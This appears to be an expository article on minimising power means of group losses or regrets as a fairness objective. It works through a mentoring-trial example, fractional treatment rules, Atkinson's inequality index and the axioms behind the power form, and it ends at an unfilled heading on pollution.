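# Raising group losses to a power: a fairness objective and what it costs in average performance

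## Groups, losses, regret and the power mean

Many decisions affect several groups of people. A school authority runs one mentoring scheme for all its pupils, and a company trains one model to make predictions about all its customers. The usual score for such a decision is its average result over everyone. An alternative is to measure how badly the decision serves each group, raise each group's loss to a power above one, and then take the average. Large losses then count disproportionately, so a decision that leaves one group far behind scores worse than one with the same average loss and less spread. Economists use this kind of formula to measure income inequality, and network engineers use a similar one to share capacity among users. More recently, researchers in machine learning and in the economics of treatment choice have used it to choose models and policies.

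### One decision for groups that respond differently

The German mentoring programme Rock Your Life!, which pairs pupils in the lowest track of secondary school with university students, shows how the problem arises. In *Can Mentoring Alleviate Family Disadvantage in Adolescence?*, Resnjanskij, Ruhose and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial of it with 308 pupils from 19 schools in ten cities. They split the pupils roughly in half by socioeconomic status (SES), measured by books at home, parents' education, single parenthood and migration. After a year the programme had raised an index of labour-market prospects by 0.64 standard deviations among the low-SES pupils. The index combines maths grades, patience and social skills, and interest in working life. Among the higher-SES pupils the estimated effect was negative but not statistically significant.

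*Leave No One Undermined* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2026) turns the trial into a planning problem. An official must decide what share of pupils to mentor but cannot use SES to choose among them, because the law forbids it, people would think it unfair, or nobody can measure SES well enough at the time. The average effect over all pupils is positive, so an official who cares only about the average mentors everybody, including the half of the pupils for whom the best estimate is a loss of 0.22. If the official could use SES, mentoring only the low-SES pupils would remove the conflict. The example treats the negative estimate as the true effect, which the trial alone does not justify. Mentoring may have no effect on higher-SES pupils, in which case mentoring everyone harms nobody.

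The two groups in the trial are about the same size, but the low-SES pupils have more influence on the average because they have almost three times as much at stake. In other cases, a group has more influence because it is larger. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, trained a standard classifier on the Adult dataset, a common machine learning benchmark, to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. White people make up about 85% of the records and Native Americans just under 1%. The model with the lowest average loss did poorly on the small groups.

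Changing the weights does not always help. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, studied networks of phones and other devices that train one shared model without pooling their data. Weighting each device by how much data it has can favor the devices with the most data, while weighting all devices equally can favor the most common type of device.

### Loss, weight and regret

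A group is a set of people or cases whose average outcome enters the score as one number. Number the groups from 1 to $g$. The group weight $w_i$ is the share that group $i$ has in the average, usually its share of the population, and the weights add up to one. The loss $L_i(d)$ is a number, zero or more, that measures how badly decision $d$ serves group $i$ on average. Lower is better. For a classifier, the loss might be the share of a group's members whom it classifies wrongly. The plain average is then

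$$w_1 L_1(d) + w_2 L_2(d) + \dots + w_g L_g(d).$$

Regret compares a group's loss with the best that the group could have had:

$$R_i(d) = L_i(d) - \min_{d'} L_i(d').$$

The second term is the lowest loss that any available decision gives group $i$, so it measures how hard the group is to serve. A group with a high loss can still have zero regret if no available decision would have given it a lower loss.

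In the mentoring case, the low-SES group gains from mentoring and the higher-SES group is harmed by it. The regret of the low-SES group is therefore its gain times the share of its pupils who go without a mentor, and the regret of the higher-SES group is its harm times the share who get one. If the official mentors everyone, the low-SES regret is 0 and the higher-SES regret is 0.22. If the official mentors 88% of pupils at random, the low-SES regret is 0.64 × 0.12 = 0.08 and the higher-SES regret is 0.22 × 0.88 = 0.19. Average regret rises from 0.12 to 0.14, while the gap in regret between the groups shrinks.

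Prediction models produce regret in the same way. Cousins gives an example with two groups of points on a plane. One straight line classifies the first group without error and another does so for the second, but no single line does both. Each group could have zero loss with its own line, but Cousins's compromise line makes one mistake in each group.

Under the plain average, loss and regret rank decisions the same way. Regret subtracts each group's difficulty from its loss, and because that difficulty doesn't depend on the decision, the subtraction lowers every decision's average by the same amount. With a power above one, loss and regret can lead to different decisions, and which to use depends on why some groups are harder to serve.

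### The power mean

The power mean of the group losses is the $p$-th root of the weighted average of their $p$-th powers:

$$M_p(d) = \left( w_1 L_1(d)^p + w_2 L_2(d)^p + \dots + w_g L_g(d)^p \right)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $p$ is at least 1, and at $p = 1$ the formula gives the plain average. The same formula works for regret, with $R_i$ in place of $L_i$.

Take two groups of equal size with losses of 1 and 3. At $p = 2$ the squares are 1 and 9, their average is 5, and the square root of 5 is 2.24. Other exponents work the same way:

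| Exponent p | Average of the p-th powers | Power mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 14 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 41 | 2.53 |
| very large | grows without limit | approaches 3 |

The power mean always lies between the average and the largest loss, and it rises with $p$ whenever the groups' losses differ. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the worst-off group counts. Minimax means choosing the decision whose largest group loss is smallest, and minimax regret is the same rule with regret in place of loss. Under minimax regret, the mentoring official chooses the share of pupils at which the two groups' regrets are equal. With effects of 0.64 and −0.22, that share is about 74%, and each group's regret is about 0.16.

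The power mean can also be read as an equally distributed equivalent, the loss that would score exactly as badly as the uneven losses if every group had it. At $p = 2$, losses of 1 and 3 are as bad as a loss of 2.24 for both groups. A decision that gives both groups a loss of 2.3 has a worse average, 2.3 against 2, and is still worse at $p = 2$, 2.3 against 2.24. At $p = 3$ it is better, because the power mean of 1 and 3 rises to 2.41. Simple algebra splits the extra penalty into an average part and an inequality part.

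Group weights affect the power mean at every finite exponent. If a group with a loss of 3 is only 1% of the population and everyone else has a loss of 1, the power mean is 1.04 at $p = 2$ and 1.89 at $p = 10$. It approaches 3 only as $p \to \infty$. Cousins found this pattern in the Adult data. As $p$ rose from 1, most of the early improvement went to Black people, a high-risk group with 9.64% of the records. The Native American group, with an even higher loss but only 0.96% of the records, saw its training loss fall sharply only at larger exponents.

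The root isn't needed to choose between decisions. The larger of two positive numbers also has the larger $p$-th root, so the decision with the smallest average of $p$-th powers also has the smallest power mean. In the comparison above, at $p = 3$, the average of the cubes is 14 for the uneven decision and 12.17 for the even one, so the even decision is better, as it is when we compare the power means, 2.41 and 2.3. Multiplying the sum by a positive constant doesn't change the choice either.

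The root does make the result easier to read, because it keeps the score in the units of the loss. Readers can then tell whether a particular group fares better or worse than the overall figure. Without the root, a loss in dollars becomes a score in dollars squared or cubed, and the scores in the middle column of the table run from 2 to 41 although the losses never change. Cousins also argues for the root on statistical grounds, because an error margin of 0.1 means something quite different on a scale of cubes than on a scale of squares.

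### Three ways of writing the exponent

Cousins writes the exponent as $p$. So do Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024) in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, where they treat the weighted average and minimax as the two ends of one family. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu raise each group's regret to the power $\alpha$. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) also uses $\alpha$, but for regret that comes from uncertainty about a treatment's effect. Both papers call $\alpha > 1$ "regret aversion". Li and colleagues write the exponent as $q + 1$, so $q = 0$ gives the plain average and $q = 1$ squares the losses. They also divide by $q + 1$, a constant that doesn't affect any decision. The notations are related by $p = \alpha = q + 1$.

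Some papers apply the power mean to benefits, where higher is better, and this changes how to read alpha. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026) does this when choosing one set of input variables for several populations. An alpha of one still gives the weighted average, but protecting the worst-off population means moving alpha *below* one, and as alpha goes to minus infinity the power mean approaches the smallest benefit. Economists call a rule that sums up benefits in one number a welfare function. Cousins coined "malfare function" for the counterpart that sums up harms, and derives both from a short list of axioms.

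### Where the exponent sits

The planner has to raise each group's figure to the power before averaging across groups. Kitagawa and colleagues point out that if a planner averages first, the exponent doesn't change the ranking of decisions, so it adds no concern for inequality. In the comparison above, the uneven decision has an average of 2 and the even one an average of 2.3. Squared, these become 4 and 5.29; cubed, 8 and 12.17. The uneven decision is preferred at every exponent, as it was under the plain average.

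The objective averages losses within each group before raising them to the power, so it ignores unevenness among a group's members. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the two groups have average losses of 1 and 3, half the members of the first group lose 0 and half lose 2, while half the members of the second lose 2 and half lose 4. The group score at $p = 2$ is still 2.24. Under a second decision, half the members of each group lose 0 and half lose 4, so both groups average 2 and the group score improves to 2.00. Applying the same power mean directly to individual losses gives 2.45 for the first decision and 2.83 for the second, which reverses the ranking. In this example, the group objective ranks the second decision as better even though it spreads losses more unevenly over people.

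Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, studied this effect with inequality indices from economics. They measured benefits rather than losses, but the same reasoning applies to the power objective. In their small example, a classifier accepts or refuses ten people in three groups. Each person gets a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved acceptance and 0 for an undeserved refusal. Inequality among the ten is 0.2 on an index built from squares. The three groups' average benefits are 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and replacing each person's benefit with the group average reduces the inequality to 0.025. The other seven eighths is inequality within groups, which no objective that uses only group averages can measure. Speicher and colleagues also proved that a decision-maker who minimises only the between-group part can increase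 overall inequality. In their tests on real datasets, some methods that removed the gaps between groups widened the gaps within them.

How finely the groups are drawn is therefore part of the objective. Dividing people by race and sex, instead of by race alone, can only raise the between-group part or leave it unchanged. If each person is a group, between-group inequality is inequality among individuals. The same holds for the power mean. In the example with losses of 0 and 2 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other, the score at $p = 2$ is 2 with one group, 2.24 with two, and 2.45 with each person as a separate group.

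Splitting a group whose members all have the same loss should not change the score, and it doesn't if groups are weighted by their share of the population. Cousins defends these weights for this reason, but grants that giving larger groups more weight may seem odd in a fairness measure. If groups are weighted equally instead, splitting one can change the score. For example, if two groups have losses of 1 and 3, splitting the second into identical halves raises the plain average from 2 to 2.33, although nobody's loss has changed.

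How the groups are drawn also changes the benchmark for regret. Kitagawa and colleagues consider a planner who calculates regret only for the coarse groups that the rule can distinguish. In the mentoring case the rule cannot distinguish between pupils, so they all form one group. Mentoring everyone is the best single decision for that group, since the average effect is positive. Its regret is then zero at every exponent, and the score omits the 0.22 that the higher-SES pupils lose.

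## How a power above one penalises uneven outcomes

Once a planner has chosen the groups and the measure of loss, the exponent determines how much unevenness between groups counts. Dividing a fixed total loss in different ways shows why unevenness counts at all. Suppose two groups of equal size have losses that add up to 4.

| Losses of the two groups | Sum | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
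| 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 10 | 28 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

As the losses move apart, the plain sum stays at 4, while the sums of squares and cubes grow. Raising one loss from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the sum of squares, but lowering the other from 2 to 1 removes only 3. Whenever $p$ is above 1, the curve $L^p$ is convex, meaning it gets steeper as $L$ grows, so an increase in the worse-off group's loss adds more to the score than an equal decrease in the other group's loss removes. At $p = 1$ the curve is a straight line and the two changes cancel. Below 1 the curve gets flatter as $L$ grows, so the score would improve as the gap widened, which is why exponents for losses start at 1.

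If two groups of equal size have losses $m + d$ and $m - d$, their average loss is $m$ and the squares of their losses sum to $2m^2 + 2d^2$. The $2d^2$ term is the penalty for unevenness at $p = 2$. It quadruples when the gap doubles, so the objective penalises large gaps much more than small ones. With cubes the sum is $2m^3 + 6md^2$, so the penalty for the same gap increases with the average loss.

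### The average and the inequality index

Real decisions seldom share out a fixed total. They usually change the average as well as the spread, and the power mean combines the two in a simple way. Kitagawa and colleagues define an inequality index, adapted from the economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 measure of income inequality, as the power mean divided by the ordinary average, minus one. Rearranging the definition gives

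$$\text{power mean} = \text{average} \times (1 + \text{inequality index}).$$

For losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2. The index is 0.118 at $p = 2$ and 0.205 at $p = 3$, which gives the power means of 2.24 and 2.41 in the earlier table. The index has no units, and doubling every group's loss leaves it unchanged. At $p = 2$, a planner would accept an average loss up to 11.8% higher to make the two groups' losses equal. At $p = 3$, the limit is 20.5%.

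At $p = 2$ the index depends only on the ratio of the standard deviation of the group losses to their average, which statisticians call the coefficient of variation. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the index is $\sqrt{1 + CV^2} - 1$. For other exponents there is a good approximation when the spread is modest:

$$\text{index} \approx \frac{p-1}{2}\, CV^2.$$

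Going from $p = 2$ to $p = 3$ thus roughly doubles the penalty on mild inequality. The approximation overstates the penalty when the spread is large. For losses of 1 and 3, it gives 0.125 at $p = 2$ and 0.25 at $p = 3$, while the true values are 0.118 and 0.205.

### What each group counts for at the margin

A planner who is adjusting a decision step by step needs to know how much the score changes when one group's loss changes slightly. The derivative of the sum of powers with respect to $L_i$ is

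$$p\, w_i\, L_i^{\,p-1}.$$

The factor $p$ is the same for every group, so a small reduction in a group's loss counts in proportion to the group's weight times its loss to the power $p - 1$. If two groups have the same weight and one has twice the loss of the other, reducing its loss by the same small amount counts 2 times as much at $p = 2$, 4 times as much at $p = 3$ and 512 times as much at $p = 10$. At $p = 1$, only the weight matters. Li and colleagues similarly describe their objective for networks of devices as putting more emphasis on devices with higher losses when the exponent is larger.

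The derivative of the power mean itself with respect to $L_i$ is $w_i (L_i / M_p)^{p-1}$. A group counts for exactly its weight when its loss equals the equally distributed equivalent $M_p$, for more when its loss is higher, and for less when it is lower. For two equally weighted groups with losses of 1 and 3, at $p = 2$, the groups count for 0.22 and 0.67 instead of 0.5 each.

These rates apply only to small changes. At losses of 1 and 3 and $p = 2$, the planner would at first accept a 3-unit rise in the first group's loss for each unit cut from the second's, but this rate falls as the gap closes. Lowering the second group's loss from 3 to 2 takes 5 off the sum of squares, so the first group's loss can rise by only about 1.45, to 2.45, before the sum returns to its original value.

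A group with zero loss has a marginal weight of zero at any exponent above 1. This strongly affects which rules the objective selects, as the mentoring programme shows.

### One mentoring rate for two groups

The two effects that Resnjanskij and colleagues estimated, 0.644 and −0.221, measure the effect of offering a pupil a mentor. Low-SES pupils made up 46% of the sample. Among pupils offered a mentor, 82% of the low-SES pupils and 90% of the higher-SES pupils met theirs at least once. Resnjanskij and colleagues suggest that mentoring may crowd out more useful things that better-off families provide, such as parental attachment or other activities.

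Kitagawa and colleagues compare three shares that the official might choose. The table gives the shares' regrets, averages and indices. Its last two columns are the power means, calculated from the trial's estimates.

| Share mentored | Low-SES regret | Higher-SES regret | Average regret | Index, p = 2 | Index, p = 3 | Power mean, p = 2 | Power mean, p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.162 | 0.180 |
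| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.158 |

At $p = 1$ the index is zero for every rule, so the best rule is the one with the lowest average regret, which is to mentor everyone. At $p = 2$ the best share to mentor is 88%, because the fall in the index from 0.36 to 0.08, compared with mentoring everyone, outweighs the rise in average regret from 0.12 to 0.14. At $p = 3$ the best share is 82%. Shares near the best one give similar results, and at $p = 2$ mentoring 82% instead of 88% raises the power mean by less than 2%.

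The best share for any exponent follows from the marginal weights. Let $s_1$ be the share of the population that gains from treatment and $t_1$ the size of the gain, and let $s_2$ and $t_2$ be the share that loses and the size of the loss. As before, the groups' regrets are $t_1(1-f)$ and $t_2 f$ when the planner treats a fraction $f$. The planner therefore minimises

$$s_1\,[t_1(1-f)]^p + s_2\,[t_2 f]^p.$$

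A small increase in $f$ lowers the first term at the rate $p\, s_1 t_1^p (1-f)^{p-1}$ and raises the second at the rate $p\, s_2 t_2^p f^{p-1}$. At the best fraction the two rates are equal. Dividing one by the other and taking the root gives

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{s_1 t_1^p}{s_2 t_2^p}\right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

For the mentoring programme at $p = 2$, the right-hand side is $(0.46 \times 0.644^2)/(0.54 \times 0.221^2)$, or about 7.2. There should be about 7.2 pupils with a mentor for every pupil without one, so 88% of pupils should have a mentor. At $p = 3$ the ratio is about 4.6, or 82%. As $p$ grows without limit, the shares stop affecting the ratio, which approaches $t_1/t_2$, about 2.9. This gives 74%, the same as the minimax-regret rule.

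The average gain per pupil is $f(s_1 t_1 - s_2 t_2)$, or 0.177 standard deviations times the fraction mentored, so leaving 12% of pupils without a mentor reduces the average gain by 12%.

| Exponent p | Best share to mentor | Average gain given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none |
| 1.5 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 82% | 18% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| very large | 74% | about a quarter |

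Kitagawa and colleagues report the shares for $p = 1$, 2 and 3. The other rows, including the minimax-regret limit, are calculated from the trial's published, rounded effects. Most of the change occurs at low exponents. Going from 1 to 3 lowers the average gain by 18%, and going from 3 to infinity lowers it by only about 8% more. The reduction cannot be larger in this example, but other problems have other limits, and general bounds need a separate argument.

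In a population of 1,000 pupils, mentoring 88% instead of 100% leaves 120 without a mentor. About 55 of them are low-SES, and together they lose about 35.5 standard deviations of improvement. The other 65 are higher-SES, and together they avoid about 14.3 standard deviations of harm. The objective still favours the change despite this net loss because the avoided harm falls on the group with the larger regret. That group is also better off, since higher-SES pupils in the trial's control group were 0.36 standard deviations ahead on the index of labour-market prospects. An objective that measured loss by those prospects, instead of using regret, could therefore favour mentoring everyone.

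The shares in the table are also much less certain than they look. The standard error of the higher-SES effect is 0.136. At $p = 2$, the best share would be 98% if the harm were one standard error smaller, at 0.085, and 73% if it were one standard error larger. Resnjanskij and colleagues report four sets of estimates with different statistical controls, which imply best shares between 88% and 97%. They prefer the set with the most controls, which gives 88%. If the true effect on higher-SES pupils is zero or positive, the best share is 100% at every exponent. Kitagawa and colleagues deal with this uncertainty when they estimate rules from data.

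### When the best rule is a fraction

The mentoring result is a case of a general one. Suppose the data describe people in detail, but the rule may use only some of that detail, such as a pupil's school year. Call the people whom the rule cannot tell apart a class. Proposition 1 of Kitagawa and colleagues describes the best rule for each class when the planner knows the true effects:

- At $p = 1$, the planner treats everyone in the class if the average effect in the class is positive and nobody if it is negative. If the average is exactly zero, any fraction is equally good.
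- At any $p$ above 1, the best rule treats a fraction of the class strictly between none and all, unless the treatment helps essentially everyone in the class or harms essentially everyone.

The marginal weights explain why it is best to treat only a fraction of a class in which some groups gain and others lose. Suppose the planner treats the whole class. The groups that gain have zero regret, so at $p > 1$ their marginal weight is zero, and withdrawing treatment from a few of their members barely raises the objective. The groups that lose have positive regret and a positive marginal weight, so withdrawing treatment from a few of their members lowers the objective by more. The planner can therefore always do better by treating slightly fewer people. The same argument in reverse shows that treating nobody is never best. Because the objective is convex in the fraction treated, it has a single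 lowest point between these extremes.

At $p = 1$ a group's weight doesn't depend on its regret. Each extra person treated changes the objective by the same amount, so the objective is linear in the number treated and lowest at one end. A planner who cares only about the average therefore treats everyone or no one, whichever gives the better average, even if nearly half the class loses from that choice.

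According to the proposition, the best rule covers only a fraction of people, but that fraction can be so close to one that the difference doesn't matter in practice. At $p = 1.1$, the mentoring formula leaves about four pupils in 100,000 without a mentor.

At $p = 2$ the best fraction is the share of the total squared treatment effect that comes from people who gain, where each person's effect is the average for their group. In the mentoring case this is 0.191 out of 0.217. The fraction therefore depends on how the effects are distributed, not only on their average. If 90% of a class gain 1 and 10% lose 5, the average effect is +0.4, so at $p = 1$ the planner treats everyone. At $p = 2$ the squares are 0.9 for those who gain and 2.5 for those who lose, so the best fraction is only 26%.

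Some planners cannot treat only a fraction of people, such as a regulator who must either approve or reject a product. Kitagawa and colleagues show that the exponent can still change the decision. In the class with the large minority harm, treating everyone scores 2.5 at $p = 2$ and treating nobody scores 0.9, so a planner limited to all or nothing would treat nobody, while one using the plain average would treat everyone. In the mentoring case, the exponent no longer changes the decision under this limit. The low-SES group has by far the larger effect, so mentoring everyone beats mentoring nobody at every $p$.

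A shortage of places can have the same effect. Kitagawa and colleagues also solve the mentoring problem when the number of mentors is limited. If there are places for fewer than 82% of pupils, the best rule is to fill them all, whether $p$ is 1, 2 or 3. The trial took place at sites with more applicants than mentors, and 153 of its 308 pupils received an offer, so raising the exponent would not have changed the best rule.

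With several classes, however, the planner at $p = 1$ gives places first to the class with the largest average gain, then to the next, until the places run out. At $p = 2$ the planner instead lowers the fraction in every class, and may leave some classes with no places.

### Lotteries and equal treatment

Under a rule that gives 88% of pupils a mentor, an official who can't tell the pupils apart has to choose at random which 12% go without, so pupils who look identical to the official get different treatment. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, names "equal treatment of equals" as a possible legal or ethical obstacle to such rules. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, treats a preference for equal treatment as deontological, meaning that it concerns how a government may treat people, whatever the results.

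One reply is that a lottery gives everyone the same chance of receiving each treatment, as Manski (2005) points out in a footnote on fractional rules. Whether that is enough depends on whether equal treatment means equal chances or equal results. People already accept lotteries for scarce places. Before the trial, when a mentoring site had too many applicants, staff sometimes flipped a coin, although they also used teachers' recommendations or took the first to apply. The power objective is harder to defend because it withholds available mentors from 12% of pupils, almost half of whom would have gained from one.

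Manski argues for fractional rules for a different reason. In an example from the 2005 paper, a new disease is spreading and there are two possible treatments, A and B. One saves everyone who gets it and the other saves nobody, and the planner thinks B has a 70% chance of being the one that works. Giving everyone B saves the whole population with probability 0.7 and loses it with probability 0.3. Splitting the population guarantees that some people survive. A planner who maximises the expected logarithm of the survival rate would give B to 70% of people. Here the lottery protects against the planner's ignorance, and everyone enters it in the same position. A planner who knew which treatment worked would have no reason to split the population.

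In the mentoring case, the reason remains even when the official knows every effect exactly. Mentoring works for one group and harms another, and the official can't act on the difference. Anyone defending the lottery therefore has to justify reducing the harm to one group at the expense of the other, and can't appeal to caution under uncertainty.

Kitagawa and colleagues argue that even when a planner can't treat a fraction of people, the fraction can be read as a probabilistic recommendation. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* similarly suggests that when a rule is fractional because the evidence is limited, the fraction provides a degree of confidence in the treatment. Its conclusion adds that carrying out a fractional rule produces more randomised data, which helps researchers estimate the treatment's effect.

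If a school treats the fraction as a recommendation, it avoids the lottery but loses the reduction in regret that justified the fraction. When a school that receives a recommendation of 88% mentors everyone, the higher-SES pupils bear the full regret of 0.22. The 88% figure is useful as a warning that an average effect can combine groups who respond in opposite directions. But a parent may misread it as the chance that mentoring will help their child. On the trial's estimates, that chance is 46% for a pupil whose SES the school does not know, assuming each group's average effect applies to all its members.

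## What welfare economics says about the power form

Instead of raising group losses to a power, a planner who wants uneven outcomes to count for more could add a penalty for the variance of the losses or for the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. Economists faced a similar choice with incomes and worked out which formulas satisfy a few simple requirements. Their result is the main argument for the power form, but applying it to losses takes some care because people want higher incomes and lower losses.

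### From transfers of income to Atkinson's index

Arthur Pigou argued in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), and again in *The Economics of Welfare*, that moving income from a rich person to a poorer one of similar temperament raises total satisfaction, because the poorer person's wants are more intense. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, Dalton (1920) turned this idea into a test for measures of inequality. A measure of inequality should fall after any transfer from a richer to a poorer person, provided the transfer does not more than reverse their positions. Economists now call this the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle.

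Some common statistics fail the test, including the mean deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. Take four groups of equal size with losses of 1, 2, 6 and 7. Moving half a unit of loss from the last group to the third gives both a loss of 6.5, but the mean deviation stays at 2.5. Dalton rejected the mean deviation for this reason. The sum of squares falls from 90 to 89.5, so the change improves an objective with $p = 2$.

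Dalton measured inequality by the welfare lost to it. He divided the total welfare that the same income would produce if shared equally by the actual total. Suppose welfare is the base-10 logarithm of income, and two people have incomes of 10 and 1,000. Equal incomes of 505 would give each a welfare of 2.70, while the actual average is 2, so the ratio is 1.35. However, the ratio depends on the zero point of the welfare scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to everyone's welfare score changes no ranking of distributions, but it lowers the ratio to 1.23.

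Economists neglected this approach for almost five decades, according to Hauser (2023), in *Welfare, state, and values*. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, then removed the arbitrary choice by measuring the waste in income instead of welfare. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had advanced similar ideas independently, as Aaberge (2017) and sixteen co-authors recall. Atkinson's method starts from the equally distributed equivalent of a set of incomes. For $N$ people with incomes $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

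$$x_{EDE} = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n^{\,1-\varepsilon} \right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)},$$

and Atkinson's index is one minus the ratio of $x_{EDE}$ to the average income. The formula is a power mean with exponent $1 - \varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it becomes the geometric mean. For incomes of 1 and 3, the equivalent income is 1.73 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1.5 at $\varepsilon = 2$. The index at $\varepsilon = 2$ is 0.25, so a society with that much aversion to inequality would give up a quarter of its income to have the rest shared equally.

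The parameter $\varepsilon$ can describe either how quickly extra income loses its value to the person who receives it or how much priority a society gives to people who have less. LIS (2017), a centre that collects income data, notes in a tribute to Atkinson that nothing in the formula is inherently utilitarian. Atkinson found that the choice of $\varepsilon$ strongly affected how countries ranked.

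Reporting the average and the inequality index separately does not avoid this value judgement. Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, explain that anyone who uses the index to rank distributions with the same average has already accepted a particular ranking of distributions with different averages. An analyst who rejects that ranking should use another index.

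### The requirements in plain words

Cousins applies the same reasoning to both benefits and harms. For losses, the requirements are:

- **Monotonicity.** If one group's loss rises and no group's loss falls, the score gets worse.
- **Symmetry.** Only the groups' losses and weights matter, not which group has which loss.
- **Continuity.** A tiny change in the losses never makes the score jump.
- **Independence of unaffected groups.** If a group has the same loss under two decisions, the size of that loss does not affect which decision is better.
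- **Independence of scale.** Multiplying every group's loss by the same positive number leaves the ranking of decisions unchanged.
- **Transfer.** Evening out a fixed total never makes the score worse.

To fix the units, Cousins also requires that doubling every loss doubles the score, and that the score is 1 when every group has a loss of 1.

Few people would object to monotonicity, symmetry or continuity. Independence of unaffected groups is more debatable, but it lets an analyst work out an equally distributed equivalent for each group, combine the results, and get the same answer as for the whole population. In the earlier example with losses of 0 and 2 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other, the groups' equivalents at $p = 2$ are 1.41 and 3.16. Their power mean is 2.45, the same as for the four individual losses. Sheriff and Maguire recommend using these equivalents to represent groups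 because, unlike group averages, they reflect inequality within each group.

### Why only power means remain

Deriving a power mean from the requirements takes several steps. The economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman proved the central theorem.

1. *The score ranks decisions by a sum.* Independence means that the trade-off between two groups' losses does not depend on anyone else's loss. The planner can therefore score each group's loss separately and add up the results, and symmetry requires the same scoring curve $f$ for everyone. Decisions then rank by $w_1 f(L_1) + \dots + w_g f(L_g)$. This step needs at least three groups, because with two groups independence adds nothing to monotonicity. Cousins's rule also has to cover finer divisions of the same people, so it meets this condition.

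2. *The curve is a power or a logarithm.* If multiplying every loss by $c$ never changes the ranking, then summing $f(cL)$ and summing $f(L)$ must always rank decisions the same way. Two such sums can differ only by a constant factor and an added constant, so $f(cL) = A f(L) + B$, where $A$ and $B$ may depend on $c$ but not on $L$. The only continuous, increasing curves with this property are the logarithm and the powers of $L$, with a minus sign in front of negative powers, up to a constant factor and an added constant.

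3. *The units require the root.* Taking the sum's $p$-th root leaves the ranking unchanged. The two requirements about units rule out every other way of rescaling the sum, which leaves the power mean.

4. *Transfer sets the range of the exponent.* As explained earlier, a curve that gets flatter as the loss grows rewards wider gaps, so for losses $p$ must be at least 1. For benefits, the planner maximises the sum, so $f$ must never get steeper and $p$ must be at most 1.

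At $p = 1$ a transfer changes nothing, so the plain average satisfies both versions. Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, shows that requiring every such transfer to improve the score rules out both the plain average and minimax. The requirements allow every finite exponent above 1 and do not favour any of them. The paper also shows that the other requirements imply the full transfer principle as long as some small transfer between the worst-off and best-off groups does no harm.

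Economists often add a "diminishing transfer" principle, which gives more weight to transfers among the worst off. Sheriff and Maguire say the power form for harms satisfies this principle in general, but it does so only when $p > 2$. At $p = 2$, a small transfer between groups with losses of 7 and 6 counts exactly as much as one between groups with losses of 2 and 1. At $p = 1.5$, the transfer between the groups with higher losses counts less than half as much as the other. A planner who is especially concerned about differences among the worst off therefore needs an exponent above 2.

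The theorem does not show that people share these requirements. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, argue that the standard version of the transfer principle may not fit how people perceive inequality. The theorem also assumes that a loss of 1 means the same for every group. If the measure understates one group's losses, the power mean magnifies the error.

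### Why a harm is not a benefit with the sign changed

Minimising the power mean of errors and maximising a power mean of accuracies can lead to different decisions, even though a classifier's error rate and accuracy add up to one and so contain the same information. In an example with two groups of equal size, option A has error rates of 0 and 0.30, and option B has an error rate of 0.18 for both groups.

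| Score | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.15 | 0.18 | A |
| Power mean of errors, p = 2 | 0.212 | 0.18 | B |
| Average accuracy | 0.85 | 0.82 | A |
| Geometric mean of accuracies | 0.837 | 0.82 | A |
| Harmonic mean of accuracies | 0.824 | 0.82 | A |

Errors of 0 and 0.30 are far apart in proportion, but accuracies of 1 and 0.70 are fairly close. Power means respond to proportions because of the scale requirement, so the errors are much more unequal by this measure. B wins at any exponent above about 1.36 when the mean is taken over errors, but only at exponents below about −1.28 when it is taken over accuracies, well below the harmonic mean's exponent of −1.

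The mismatch grows as errors become rarer. If every error rate in the example is ten times smaller, the power mean of errors still ranks B first at the same exponents, but the power mean of accuracies does so only at exponents below about −26. So no fixed exponent for accuracies can reproduce the rankings that an exponent for errors gives.

Cousins proves a more general version for benefits defined as a constant minus the loss. As the constant grows, the power mean of these benefits approaches the constant minus the average loss, whatever the exponent, so the concern for inequality disappears. For error rates, 1 is a natural choice of constant. Other losses, such as squared error, have no upper limit, so any constant is arbitrary.

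The two scales also behave differently near zero. If one group has an accuracy of 1 and the other an accuracy of 0, the geometric mean is 0, but raising the second group's accuracy to 0.01 raises the mean to 0.1. For losses with $p$ at least 1, the power mean never changes by more than the largest change in any group's loss. Cousins therefore finds malfare easier to estimate from limited data than welfare, which gives a planner who already measures outcomes as losses good reason to keep doing so.

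### Applying Atkinson's index to pollution

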